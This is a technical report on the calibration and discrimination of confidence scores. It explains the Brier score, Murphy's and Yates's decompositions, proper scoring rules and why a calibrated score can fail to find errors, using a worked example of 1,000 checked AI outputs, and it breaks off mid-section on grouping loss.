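# Calibration and discrimination in probabilistic forecasts: what the Brier score decomposition shows and what a safety argument needs

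## Confidence scores and the two questions asked of them

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that comes with an output and stands for the probability that the output is correct. Examples include a 70% chance of rain, the 0.93 that an image classifier attaches to the label "cat", and the "8/10" that a language model writes after its answer to a mathematics problem. People use these scores to decide which outputs to accept without checking.

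Statisticians ask two separate questions about confidence scores. The first is about *calibration*, which is whether the scores match how often outputs are correct. For example, about 80% of outputs with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The second is about *discrimination*, which is whether wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability forecasts, combines both, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into parts that measure them separately. The split matters for safety arguments based on confidence scores because some require accurate scores and others require a way to find the errors.

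Brom and Weigang (2026) open *Confidence Is Not a Promise* with a program that sorts customer messages. A model reads a message and a list of departments and returns "billing, 0.97". They argue that the number can support a claim about groups of decisions, that about 97 in 100 messages with confidence 0.97 belong where the model put them, but no claim about the individual message. They treat whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones as a separate measurement. The evaluation in *ReFIne* (2025), a framework for making the reasoning of language models more trustworthy, also uses one measure for whether the stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers and another for whether it matches accuracy.

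A model can do well on one question and poorly on the other. ADNEX is a statistical model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX ranked the women well, giving a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher estimate than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one about 91% of the time. But its estimates were too low overall, adding up to only about 353 malignancies instead of 434.

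### The event "this output is correct"

Both questions need a yes-or-no outcome. In weather forecasting the outcome is rain or no rain, and for ADNEX it is malignant or benign. For the outputs of an AI system it is correct or wrong, whatever the output itself was (a department, a diagnosis, a proof). Write $y_i = 1$ if output $i$ is correct and $y_i = 0$ if it is wrong, and write $p_i$ for its confidence. The *base rate* is the share of all $n$ outputs that are correct:

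$$\bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i .$$

A model that chooses among five departments produces five probabilities, and this reduction keeps only the largest. It is easier to get that one right on average than to get all five right together. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, call the easier requirement "confidence calibration" and complain that later authors have not always noticed how much weaker it is. But the easier requirement is the relevant one for a program that accepts or rejects an answer by its confidence.

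From here on, confidence means the probability that an output is correct, and correct outputs are the positive class. A researcher looking for errors may prefer to treat errors as the positive class and use $1 - p_i$ as the score, which is harmless as long as both change together.

A field named "confidence" may not hold a probability, so its definition is also worth checking. Jev, one of the two models that Brom and Weigang tested, returns a rescaled figure, $(kc - 1)/(k - 1)$, where $c$ is the probability of the chosen option and $k$ is the number of options. With two options and $c = 0.75$, the figure is 0.5, which a reader could mistake for the probability of the chosen option.

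### Three scores for the same 1,000 outputs

Suppose someone has checked all 1,000 of a system's outputs and found 900 correct and 100 wrong, so the base rate of correct outputs is 0.90. Each output has three confidence scores. Score A is 0.90 for every output. Score B is 0.98 for 800 outputs and 0.58 for the other 200. Score C is 0.999 for the same 800 outputs and 0.95 for the other 200.

| Score | Confidence | Outputs | Correct | Wrong |
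|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 0.98 | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| B | 0.58 | 200 | 116 | 84 |
| C | 0.999 | 800 | 784 | 16 |
| C | 0.95 | 200 | 116 | 84 |

The best choice among the three may depend on whether the job is to report how often the system fails or to pick 200 outputs for a person to recheck.

### Definitions and formulas

A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

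$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p) = p .$$

Calibration means that among the outputs with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe this as being able to accept the predictions "at face value". A single forecast isn't enough to check this. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which the forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

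Van Calster and colleagues call the definition above moderate calibration. They also describe a looser version, mean calibration, which requires only that the average confidence equal the base rate, and a stricter one, strong calibration, which requires confidence to match the observed frequency for every combination of the model's inputs. They regard strong calibration as practically unachievable.

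*Recalibration* repairs the numbers after the fact. It replaces each confidence value $p$ by a function of it, ideally

$$g(p) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p),$$

so that if 58% of the outputs with confidence 0.95 turn out correct, 0.95 becomes 0.58. In practice one has to estimate $g$ from outputs whose correctness is already known, and then apply it to new ones.

The usual summary of how far a score is from calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the outputs into groups with the same or similar confidence. Group $k$ has $n_k$ outputs, average confidence $p_k$ and observed success rate $\bar y_k$. Then

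$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar y_k - p_k \rvert ,$$

the average gap between confidence and success rate, with larger groups counting for more. Silva Filho and colleagues would rather read the E as "estimated", since the quantity always comes from a finite sample.

*Discrimination* compares the confidence of correct outputs with the confidence of wrong ones. There is none at all if both kinds have the same distribution of confidence,

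$$P(\text{score} = p \mid \text{correct}) = P(\text{score} = p \mid \text{wrong}) \quad \text{for every } p ,$$

and it is perfect if every correct output has higher confidence than every wrong one. The common measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve comes from moving an acceptance threshold from high to low and plotting the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one correct output and one wrong output at random, with confidences $S^{+}$ and $S^{-}$. Then

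$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^{+} = S^{-}) ,$$

the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence, with ties counting one half. A score without discrimination has an AUROC of 0.5. Only the order of the values enters, never their size.

The AUROC often measures how well a classifier separates two classes, such as sick and healthy patients. Here it measures how well confidence separates the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists, who have long asked people how sure they are of their answers, have separate names for these two uses. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes an ordinary ("type 1") ROC curve for the judgements themselves and a "type 2" curve for the confidence in them. Every AUROC in the running example is type 2.

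The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 means full confidence in every correct output and none in any wrong one. Brier (1950), writing for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned about forecasters who played the scoring system instead of forecasting the weather. His formula adds the squared differences between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the score of the modern two-outcome version. He gives an example of ten real forecasts that score 0.19, on occasions when it rained three times in ten. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Both conventions are still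 in use (Brom and Weigang sum over the options, as Brier did), so comparing scores across papers requires checking which one each paper uses.

Brier's remedy for gaming was a score that leaves the forecaster nothing to gain by misreporting. The modern name for this property is a *proper scoring rule*: a rule under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. For the Brier score it takes one line to show. Suppose an output is correct with probability $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected penalty is

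$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) .$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero only when $p = q$. If forecasts were scored by absolute difference instead, the expected score would be $q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q)$, which is linear in $p$. With $q = 0.7$, this is lowest at $p = 1$, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would get the best expected score by reporting 1.

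The Brier score is *strictly* proper because $p = q$ is the only best choice under it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the misclassification rate as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so a forecaster who believes 0.7 gets the same score by stating 0.99.

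### Different names in different fields

Weather forecasters, medical statisticians, machine-learning researchers and psychologists worked on these questions largely within their own literatures, and the vocabulary shows it.

| | Weather forecasting | Medicine | Machine learning | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches frequency | reliability | calibration | calibration | metacognitive calibration |
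| Confidence separates outcomes | resolution, discrimination | discrimination | discrimination, refinement, sharpness | metacognitive sensitivity |
| Plot of stated against observed frequency | reliability diagram | calibration plot | reliability diagram | calibration curve |
| Area under the ROC curve | ROC area | c statistic | AUROC, AUC | type 2 AUROC |
| Adjusting the numbers afterwards | calibration | logistic recalibration | post-hoc calibration, Platt scaling | – |

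Most of these terms are synonyms, but a few are misleading, especially *reliability*. In weather forecasting it means calibration, and as a part of the Brier score it is a penalty, so a *low* reliability is good. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on people's probability judgements, follows this usage, with 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for complete certainty that is always wrong. *ReFIne* instead groups calibration and discrimination under the heading "Reliability". Both senses differ from the engineering one, which concerns how often a system fails. A system that fails half the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.5 has a perfect reliability of 0 in the weather forecasting sense.

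*Sharpness* has at least two meanings. In JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a methods guide written by meteorologists, it is the tendency to forecast probabilities near 0 or 1, regardless of the outcomes. Forecasts of 0.99 and 0.01 assigned by coin toss would be very sharp but worthless. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) therefore connects sharpness with the information in a forecast only if the forecast is calibrated. Machine-learning papers often include the outcomes in the definition. *Parity Calibration* (2023) computes sharpness by squaring the observed event rate in each group of forecasts and averaging, which equals resolution, as meteorologists define it, plus the square of the base rate. *Refinement* usually means much the same as resolution, but lower is better when it is expressed as a "refinement loss".

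Meteorologists also use both *resolution* and *discrimination*, with different meanings. DTC's *Attributes of Forecast Quality* describes discrimination as roughly the inverse of resolution. Resolution is how much the share of correct outputs differs between confidence levels, such as 0.98 and 0.58. Discrimination is how much confidence differs between correct and wrong outputs. Both can be calculated from the same table of counts, grouped by confidence for resolution and by outcome for discrimination. If the share correct is the same in every confidence group, then correct and wrong outputs have the same distribution of confidence, and vice versa, so if either resolution or discrimination is absent, both are. Otherwise they are different quantities on different scales. The Brier score contains resolution, while the AUROC measures discrimination.

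## Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

The Brier score, introduced in 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Meteorologists arrived at the standard formula for separating them in 1973. The formula takes only a few lines of algebra to derive, and it explains why score C gets a worse Brier score than the constant score A, even though C separates errors as well as score B does.

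### From Brier to Murphy

Brier's 1950 note includes a table of 85 rain forecasts grouped by stated probability. The stated probabilities were related to how often it rained but did not match it, so Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. He added that even a good match would not show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster uses each probability, and forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful. He did not express this as a formula.

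In *On Subjective Probability Forecasting* (1963), Frederick Sanders, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the forecaster's work into two jobs, sorting and labelling. Sorting means grouping days into categories ordered from least to most likely to have rain. Labelling means assigning a probability to each category. Sanders showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of the sorting and a measure of the labelling. In the running example, scores B and C sort the 1,000 outputs identically but label them differently. When Sanders analysed forecasts by instructors and students at his institute, even the inexperienced forecasters did well at both jobs, except with events that happened very rarely or nearly always.

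Sanders's measure of sorting depends on the weather as well as on the forecaster. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, someone who puts every day into the same category still gets a good value. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced a partition with three terms: the uncertainty of the events, the reliability of the forecasts, and a new measure of their resolution. Murphy notes in the abstract that the new reliability measure is equivalent to the original one, up to a linear rescaling, but that the new resolution measure is not. According to the psychologist J. Frank Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, the new partition divides Sanders's sorting measure into a part that outside forces determine and a part that the forecaster controls.

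Sanders used "resolution" for his sorting measure, for which lower is better, but in Murphy's formula a higher resolution term is better. This report uses Murphy's meaning from here on.

### The derivation

Sort the outputs into groups so that every output in group $k$ has the same confidence $p_k$. As before, $\bar y_k$ is the share of correct outputs in the group and $\bar y$ is the base rate. Write $w_k = n_k/n$ for the group's share of all outputs. A correct output in group $k$ adds $(1-p_k)^2$ to the sum of squared differences and a wrong one adds $p_k^2$, so

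$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k\left[\bar y_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-\bar y_k)\,p_k^2\right].$$

Multiply out the bracket for one group, then add and subtract $\bar y_k^2$:

$$p_k^2 - 2p_k\bar y_k + \bar y_k = (p_k-\bar y_k)^2 + \bar y_k(1-\bar y_k).$$

This is the same identity that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed success rate in place of the true probability. Averaging it over the groups gives the two-part form:

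$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}_{\text{refinement loss}} .$$

The calibration loss measures what Sanders called labelling, and the refinement loss measures what he called sorting. The refinement loss is the average variance of the outcomes within a group. It is zero only if every group is entirely correct or entirely wrong. Part of it may be due to chance that no score could predict. The rest is grouping loss, which comes from giving the same confidence to outputs whose true chances of being correct differ.

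The last step uses the law of total variance: the variance of a quantity equals its average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. An outcome that is 1 with frequency $\bar y$ and 0 otherwise has variance $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, so

$$\bar y(1-\bar y) = \sum_k w_k\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k) + \sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2 .$$

To check this, note that $\sum_k w_k\bar y_k = \bar y$. The first sum on the right is then $\bar y - \sum_k w_k\bar y_k^2$ and the second is $\sum_k w_k\bar y_k^2 - \bar y^2$, and the squares of the group rates cancel. Solving for the refinement loss and substituting gives Murphy's decomposition:

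$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

The reliability term is an older name for the calibration loss. It is similar to the expected calibration error, but it squares the gap between confidence and success rate instead of taking the absolute value. Resolution is the variance of the success rate across groups. It is zero when every group has the same success rate, and it reaches its maximum, the uncertainty term, when every group is all correct or all wrong. The three terms combine to give the exact Brier score only if all forecasts in a group have the same confidence. Wider bins require two more terms, as Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*.

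The confidence values $p_k$ only define the groups and do not appear in the formula for resolution. Yates points out that one could compute resolution even if the forecaster's categories were not numbers. For example, a system that marked its outputs "sure" and "unsure" would have a resolution term but no reliability term.

He also had doubts about what high resolution means when the event is "my answer is correct". One of his examples is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. With two options, anyone who knows that an answer is wrong also knows the right one, so it is hard to see how a person could have perfect resolution and still make mistakes. This argument is weaker for open-ended outputs, because a reader can find a gap in a proof without being able to fill it.

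### The three scores decomposed

The base rate is 0.90, so uncertainty is $0.90 \times 0.10 = 0.09$ for all three scores. Score A has one group, with confidence 0.90 and success rate 0.90, so its reliability and resolution terms are both zero. Score B is calibrated, which makes its reliability term zero, and its resolution is

$$0.8\,(0.98-0.90)^2 + 0.2\,(0.58-0.90)^2 = 0.0051 + 0.0205 = 0.0256 .$$

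Score C has the same groups as B and therefore the same resolution. Its reliability term is

$$0.8\,(0.999-0.98)^2 + 0.2\,(0.95-0.58)^2 = 0.0003 + 0.0274 = 0.0277 .$$

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.0277 | 0.0256 | 0.0900 | 0.0921 |

Almost all of C's reliability term comes from the 200 outputs with confidence 0.95, of which only 58% are correct. That term is slightly larger than C's resolution term, so C's Brier score is 0.0021 worse than A's. But A has no discrimination, while C has as much as B and needs only better-calibrated confidence values. Someone who saw only the last column would think A and C about equally good and might prefer A, because a Brier score alone doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination is missing.

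If two scores for the same outputs have equal Brier scores, the one with better resolution must have worse reliability, as Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. The gain in resolution equals the loss in reliability, so two scores with nearly equal Brier scores may still differ greatly on both.

Comparing Brier scores across different sets of outcomes can also mislead, because the uncertainty term changes. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, the first with a Brier score of 0.13 and the second with 0.23. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's, so the uncertainty terms are 0.09 and 0.2475. The first has the better score but did 0.04 worse than someone who always stated the base rate would have done, while the second did 0.0175 better.

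This matters for confidence scores even when two systems answer the same questions, because the base rate is each system's own accuracy. A system that is right 99% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.0099, less than a sixth of B's, although its confidence doesn't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones.

### The terms as differences between Brier scores

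Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometrical. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a shorter route that also makes the terms easier to interpret. He compares the Brier scores of three forecasts: the issued forecast $p$, the recalibrated forecast $q$, which replaces each $p_k$ by the observed success rate $\bar y_k$, and a constant forecast $r$, which always states the base rate. Then

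$$\text{reliability} = \text{Brier}(p) - \text{Brier}(q), \qquad \text{resolution} = \text{Brier}(r) - \text{Brier}(q), \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \text{Brier}(r) .$$

In the running example, recalibrating forecast C replaces 0.999 with 0.98 and 0.95 with 0.58, which gives forecast B. Forecast A is the constant forecast. The reliability term of C is therefore $0.0921 - 0.0644 = 0.0277$, the amount by which recalibration would lower its Brier score. Its resolution is $0.0900 - 0.0644 = 0.0256$, the amount by which B's score is lower than A's.

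Machine-learning researchers have adopted the same interpretation. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes calibration error as the part of the loss that the best possible post-processing would remove, and refinement error as the part that would remain. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error by fitting a recalibration function, applying it, and measuring how far the loss falls.

The shorter route also shows that the terms depend on two choices that are not visible in the original formula. The first is the recalibration method. Siegert took 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature and converted them into probabilities that a summer would be warmer than the one before. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139. Sorting them into five bins and replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of warmer summers in its bin lowered the score to 0.116. Fitting a smooth logistic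 curve instead lowered it only to 0.128. Reliability was therefore about 0.022 with the bins and 0.010 with the curve, and resolution was 0.125 and 0.113 respectively. Siegert fitted both methods to the same years that he scored, so the larger improvement from the bins may be partly overfitting.

The other choice is to use a constant forecast as the benchmark. Siegert argues that the base rate is often a poor benchmark, and that the benchmark should be whatever forecast people would use if they did not have the one under evaluation. In the temperature data, a benchmark that used the previous year's temperature was harder to beat than the long-run average, and switching to it cut resolution on a related score for temperatures from 0.079 to 0.043 and left reliability unchanged. The base rate could also be a poor benchmark for confidence scores. Suppose a system is usually right about arithmetic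 and often wrong about law. A confidence score that depends only on the subject of the question would have positive resolution against the overall base rate, but none against a benchmark equal to the system's accuracy in each subject.

### Other proper scoring rules

The decomposition does not depend on squaring the differences. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar one for any proper scoring rule with two outcomes, and Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to any finite number of outcomes. Let $s(p,q)$ be the expected penalty for stating $p$ when the true probability is $q$. Bröcker defines two quantities from it:

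$$e(q) = s(q,q), \qquad d(p,q) = s(p,q) - s(q,q) .$$

The *entropy* $e(q)$ is the penalty that remains even for a forecaster who states the true probability. The *divergence* $d(p,q)$ is the extra penalty for stating $p$ instead. Under a strictly proper rule the divergence is zero if $p = q$ and positive otherwise. The average penalty is then

$$\sum_k w_k\, d(p_k,\bar y_k) \;-\; \sum_k w_k\, d(\bar y,\bar y_k) \;+\; e(\bar y) ,$$

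which is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty again. For the Brier score, $d(p,q) = (p-q)^2$ and $e(q) = q(1-q)$, and the formula reduces to Murphy's.

The other common case is the *log score*, whose penalty is $-\ln p$ for a correct output and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. Its entropy and divergence are

$$e(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q), \qquad d(p,q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} ,$$

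which information theorists know as the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the three scores they give:

| Score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.3251 | 0.3251 |
| B | 0 | 0.1106 | 0.3251 | 0.2145 |
| C | 0.1544 | 0.1106 | 0.3251 | 0.3689 |

The order is the same as before, but C is now 13% worse than A instead of 2%, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Each of the 16 wrong outputs with confidence 0.999 has a penalty of 6.9, and together they make up 30% of C's total, compared with 17% under the Brier score. A single wrong output with confidence 1 would make the log score infinite, however good the other 999 were, which is why Yates preferred the Brier score.

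Bröcker also showed which comparisons of resolution hold under every strictly proper rule. He calls one forecast *sufficient* for another if someone who has only the first can imitate the second, adding random noise where necessary, so that the imitation has the same statistical relation to the outcomes. The sufficient forecast always has at least as much resolution as the other. Anyone who has B can produce A by ignoring B, so B never has less resolution than A. Relabelling turns B into C and C into B, so they have equal resolution under every rule.

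No such guarantee covers the total penalty of an uncalibrated score, and the ranking of A and C depends on the rule. Suppose a user incurs a loss of 0.97 for accepting a wrong output and 0.03 for rejecting a correct one. The user does best to accept an output only if its chance of being correct is above 97%, so this loss is a proper scoring rule, though not a strictly proper one. With score A, the user rejects every output, for an average loss of $0.90 \times 0.03 = 0.0270$. With score C, the user accepts the 800 outputs with confidence 0.999 and rejects the rest, for an average loss of $0.016 \times 0.97 + 0.116 \times 0.03 = 0.0190$. Adding the Brier score to this loss produces a strictly proper rule, under which C beats A by 0.1111 to 0.1170. So C is worse than A under the Brier score and the log score, but better for some reasonable users.

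Other researchers extended the decomposition to forecasts of averages and of quantiles. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) gives a general version that covers all of these cases. Pohle describes calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and resolution as information content. He applied the decomposition to forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which are much better for the current quarter than for the next one. The forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration. The whole drop in quality came from lower resolution, meaning that forecasts for the next quarter contained less information.

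Weather forecasts had shown the same pattern much earlier. Yates reports that Sanders reviewed years of forecasts in 1973 and found that the labelling term was usually a much smaller part of the Brier score than the sorting term. Forecasts four days ahead were worse than forecasts one day ahead largely because the sorting was worse. Sanders concluded that removing all miscalibration would not have made the forecasts significantly more skilful. By contrast, recalibrating score C would lower its Brier score by 30%.

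### Yates's covariance decomposition

The main alternative to Murphy's formula comes from Yates, who thought that researchers paid too much attention to calibration. It treats the Brier score as an ordinary mean squared difference and expands it into means, variances and a covariance. With $\bar p$ for the average confidence,

$$\text{Brier} = \bar y(1-\bar y) + \operatorname{Var}(p) + (\bar p-\bar y)^2 - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p,y) .$$

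The uncertainty term is the same as in Murphy's formula. The squared difference between average confidence and base rate measures overall bias, a failure of mean calibration. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the covariance equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ times the gap between the average confidence of correct outputs and the average confidence of wrong ones. This decomposition doesn't require grouping, so it applies directly to a score that never takes the same value twice.

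| Score | Uncertainty | Variance of confidence | Squared bias | Twice the covariance | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0.0900 | 0.0256 | 0 | 0.0512 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.0900 | 0.0004 | 0.0080 | 0.0063 | 0.0921 |

C's confidence is too high overall, averaging 0.989 when only 90% of the outputs are correct. The squared bias measures this overall error, while Murphy's reliability term, a sum of squares over groups, doesn't separate it from errors that differ between groups. However, the squared bias misses errors that cancel across groups. If the two values of B were 0.95 and 0.70, average confidence would still be 0.90 and the squared bias would be zero, but the reliability term would be 0.0036 because both values would be wrong.

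The covariance understates C's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. B and C put exactly the same outputs in the lower group, but C's covariance is only about an eighth of B's because C's two confidence values are so close together. C's average confidence is 0.993 for correct outputs and 0.958 for wrong ones, against 0.928 and 0.644 for B. Resolution doesn't depend on the confidence values assigned to the groups, so it is equal for both.

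Unlike resolution, the covariance can be negative, so it shows whether forecasts were higher or lower on average when the event occurred. Yates asked 38 people at two Michigan universities to forecast 20 college basketball games, of which the home team won 13. Always stating the home team's actual success rate of 65% would have scored 0.2275, and only nine of the 38 did better. The best forecaster scored 0.1762, with a covariance of 0.0637. The worst scored 0.3686, with a covariance of −0.0171, which was negative because this person gave home teams a higher chance on average in the games they lost than in the games they won.

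Two imaginary market analysts show this more clearly. When Analyst A gives a stock a 20% or 70% chance of rising, it rises 20% or 70% of the time, respectively. When Analyst B gives a 20% chance, the stock always rises, and when B gives a 70% chance, it never does, so B has perfect resolution. Yates thinks a smart investor should prefer B, because doing the opposite of what B's forecasts suggest could make a fortune. But the investor has to know B's record first. Someone who trusted the stated probabilities would lose money. B's Brier score would be between 0.49 and 0.64, depending on how often B used each number, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

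Whether such a forecaster counts as informative therefore depends on which recalibrations are allowed. Replacing each of Analyst B's forecasts with its observed frequency makes them perfect. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, also state Murphy's identity for recalibration by isotonic regression, which fits a function from confidence to success rate that may rise or stay level but never fall. For Analyst B, that function would be constant and resolution would be zero. The isotonic version is more appropriate for a safety check that accepts high confidence and rejects low confidence, because the check relies on the existing order of the scores.

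Yates's variance term is awkward to interpret. It raises the Brier score, which suggests that forecasters should vary their forecasts as little as possible, but a forecaster who never varies them has no covariance either. Yates's advice was to keep the variance as low as the covariance allows. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, removes the awkwardness by regrouping the terms. With $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_y$ for the standard deviations of confidence and outcome,

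$$\text{Brier} = (\sigma_p-\sigma_y)^2 + 2\left(\sigma_p\sigma_y - \operatorname{Cov}(p,y)\right) + (\bar p-\bar y)^2 .$$

No term can be negative, and all three are zero only when the score is perfect, which means confidence is 1 in every correct output and 0 in every wrong one. The formula shows that confidence should have the same average as the outcomes, vary as much as they do, and be perfectly correlated with them.

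| Score | Variance mismatch | Covariance deficit | Squared bias | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0900 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| B | 0.0196 | 0.0448 | 0 | 0.0644 |
| C | 0.0786 | 0.0055 | 0.0080 | 0.0921 |

This describes a perfect score more clearly than the original does, but the separate terms are poor measures of how good an imperfect score is. The constant score A has no covariance deficit, while B, the best of the three, has the largest. The deficit grows with the spread of the confidence values, so a score that hardly varies has a small one. B and C have the same correlation with the outcomes, 0.53, and C's deficit is smaller only because its values are closer together. B also has a variance mismatch although it is calibrated, because a calibrated score varies as much as the outcomes do only if it is never wrong.

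Yates's formula better explains the difference between two scores on the same outputs, since the uncertainty term cancels. C's score is worse than A's by $0.0080 + 0.0004 - 0.0063 = 0.0021$. The first two terms are the increases from C's overconfidence and spread, and the third is the reduction from its covariance. *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (Nakatani and Hashimoto, 2026) develops this kind of comparison for medical prediction models and applies it to models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days. Models with similar Brier scores differed much more in spread and in how well their predictions followed patients' risk, but these differences largely cancelled in the total.

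## Why a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for finding errors

Score A has a reliability term of zero, the best possible value, but it gives no help to someone who wants to find the 100 wrong outputs. The argument is short:

1. Calibration constrains only averages. Among the outputs with confidence $p$, a share $p$ must be correct, and any of them may be the wrong ones.
2. A constant score equal to the base rate meets this constraint, because all the outputs form one group and the success rate of that group is the base rate.
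3. A constant score can't rank any output above another.
4. So a score can be calibrated and have no ability to find errors.

DeGroot and Fienberg describe the forecaster who always states the base rate as "well-calibrated but clearly useless" to anyone who already knows it.

Suppose a reviewer has time to recheck 200 outputs and must choose them by score A alone. All 1,000 have confidence 0.90, so the reviewer can only draw lots, and 200 outputs drawn by lot contain 20 errors on average. The same rate holds for a sample of any size. If a selection rule uses only a constant score and chance, then

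$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{selected}) = P(\text{wrong}) = 0.10 .$$

An acceptance threshold doesn't help either. A threshold of 0.90 or lower accepts everything, including all 100 errors, and a higher one accepts nothing. With score B, the reviewer would recheck the 200 outputs with confidence 0.58, find 84 errors and miss the 16 among the other 800. With score C, the reviewer would recheck the same 200 outputs, despite the score's poor calibration.

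*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. A forecaster who said 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one would have a reliability term of 0.0625 but would still separate the days perfectly.

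Calibration constrains a score very little. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that any distribution of forecasts whose mean is the base rate could belong to a calibrated forecaster. With a base rate of 0.90, these distributions include those of score A, score B, and a perfect score that is 1 for the 900 correct outputs and 0 for the 100 wrong ones.

Calibration is still useful for making decisions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. This person should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If a calibrated forecast is the only information the person has, applying that rule to the forecast is the best policy, even if better forecasts exist. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart,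 2026) proves a general version: calibrated forecasts leave users with no regret in the long run, whatever their (bounded) gains and losses. Regret here means what a user could have gained by responding differently to the same forecasts. Users of score A have no regret, because the best response to a score that never changes is to treat every output alike. Regret doesn't include what they would have gained by using a different score.

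### Grouping loss

Two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Gopalan and Hu see no contradiction in this, since each number is an average over a different set of days. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) make the more general point in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* that calibration is relative to the information a score keeps. A system may have a lot of information about an output, such as the question, its subject and the network's internal activations. The confidence score compresses all this into one number, and calibration concerns only that number.

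To measure what the compression loses, write $X$ for everything available about an output, $S$ for its confidence, and $Y$ for the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Then define

$$C = P(\text{correct} \mid S), \qquad Q = P(\text{correct} \mid X) .$$

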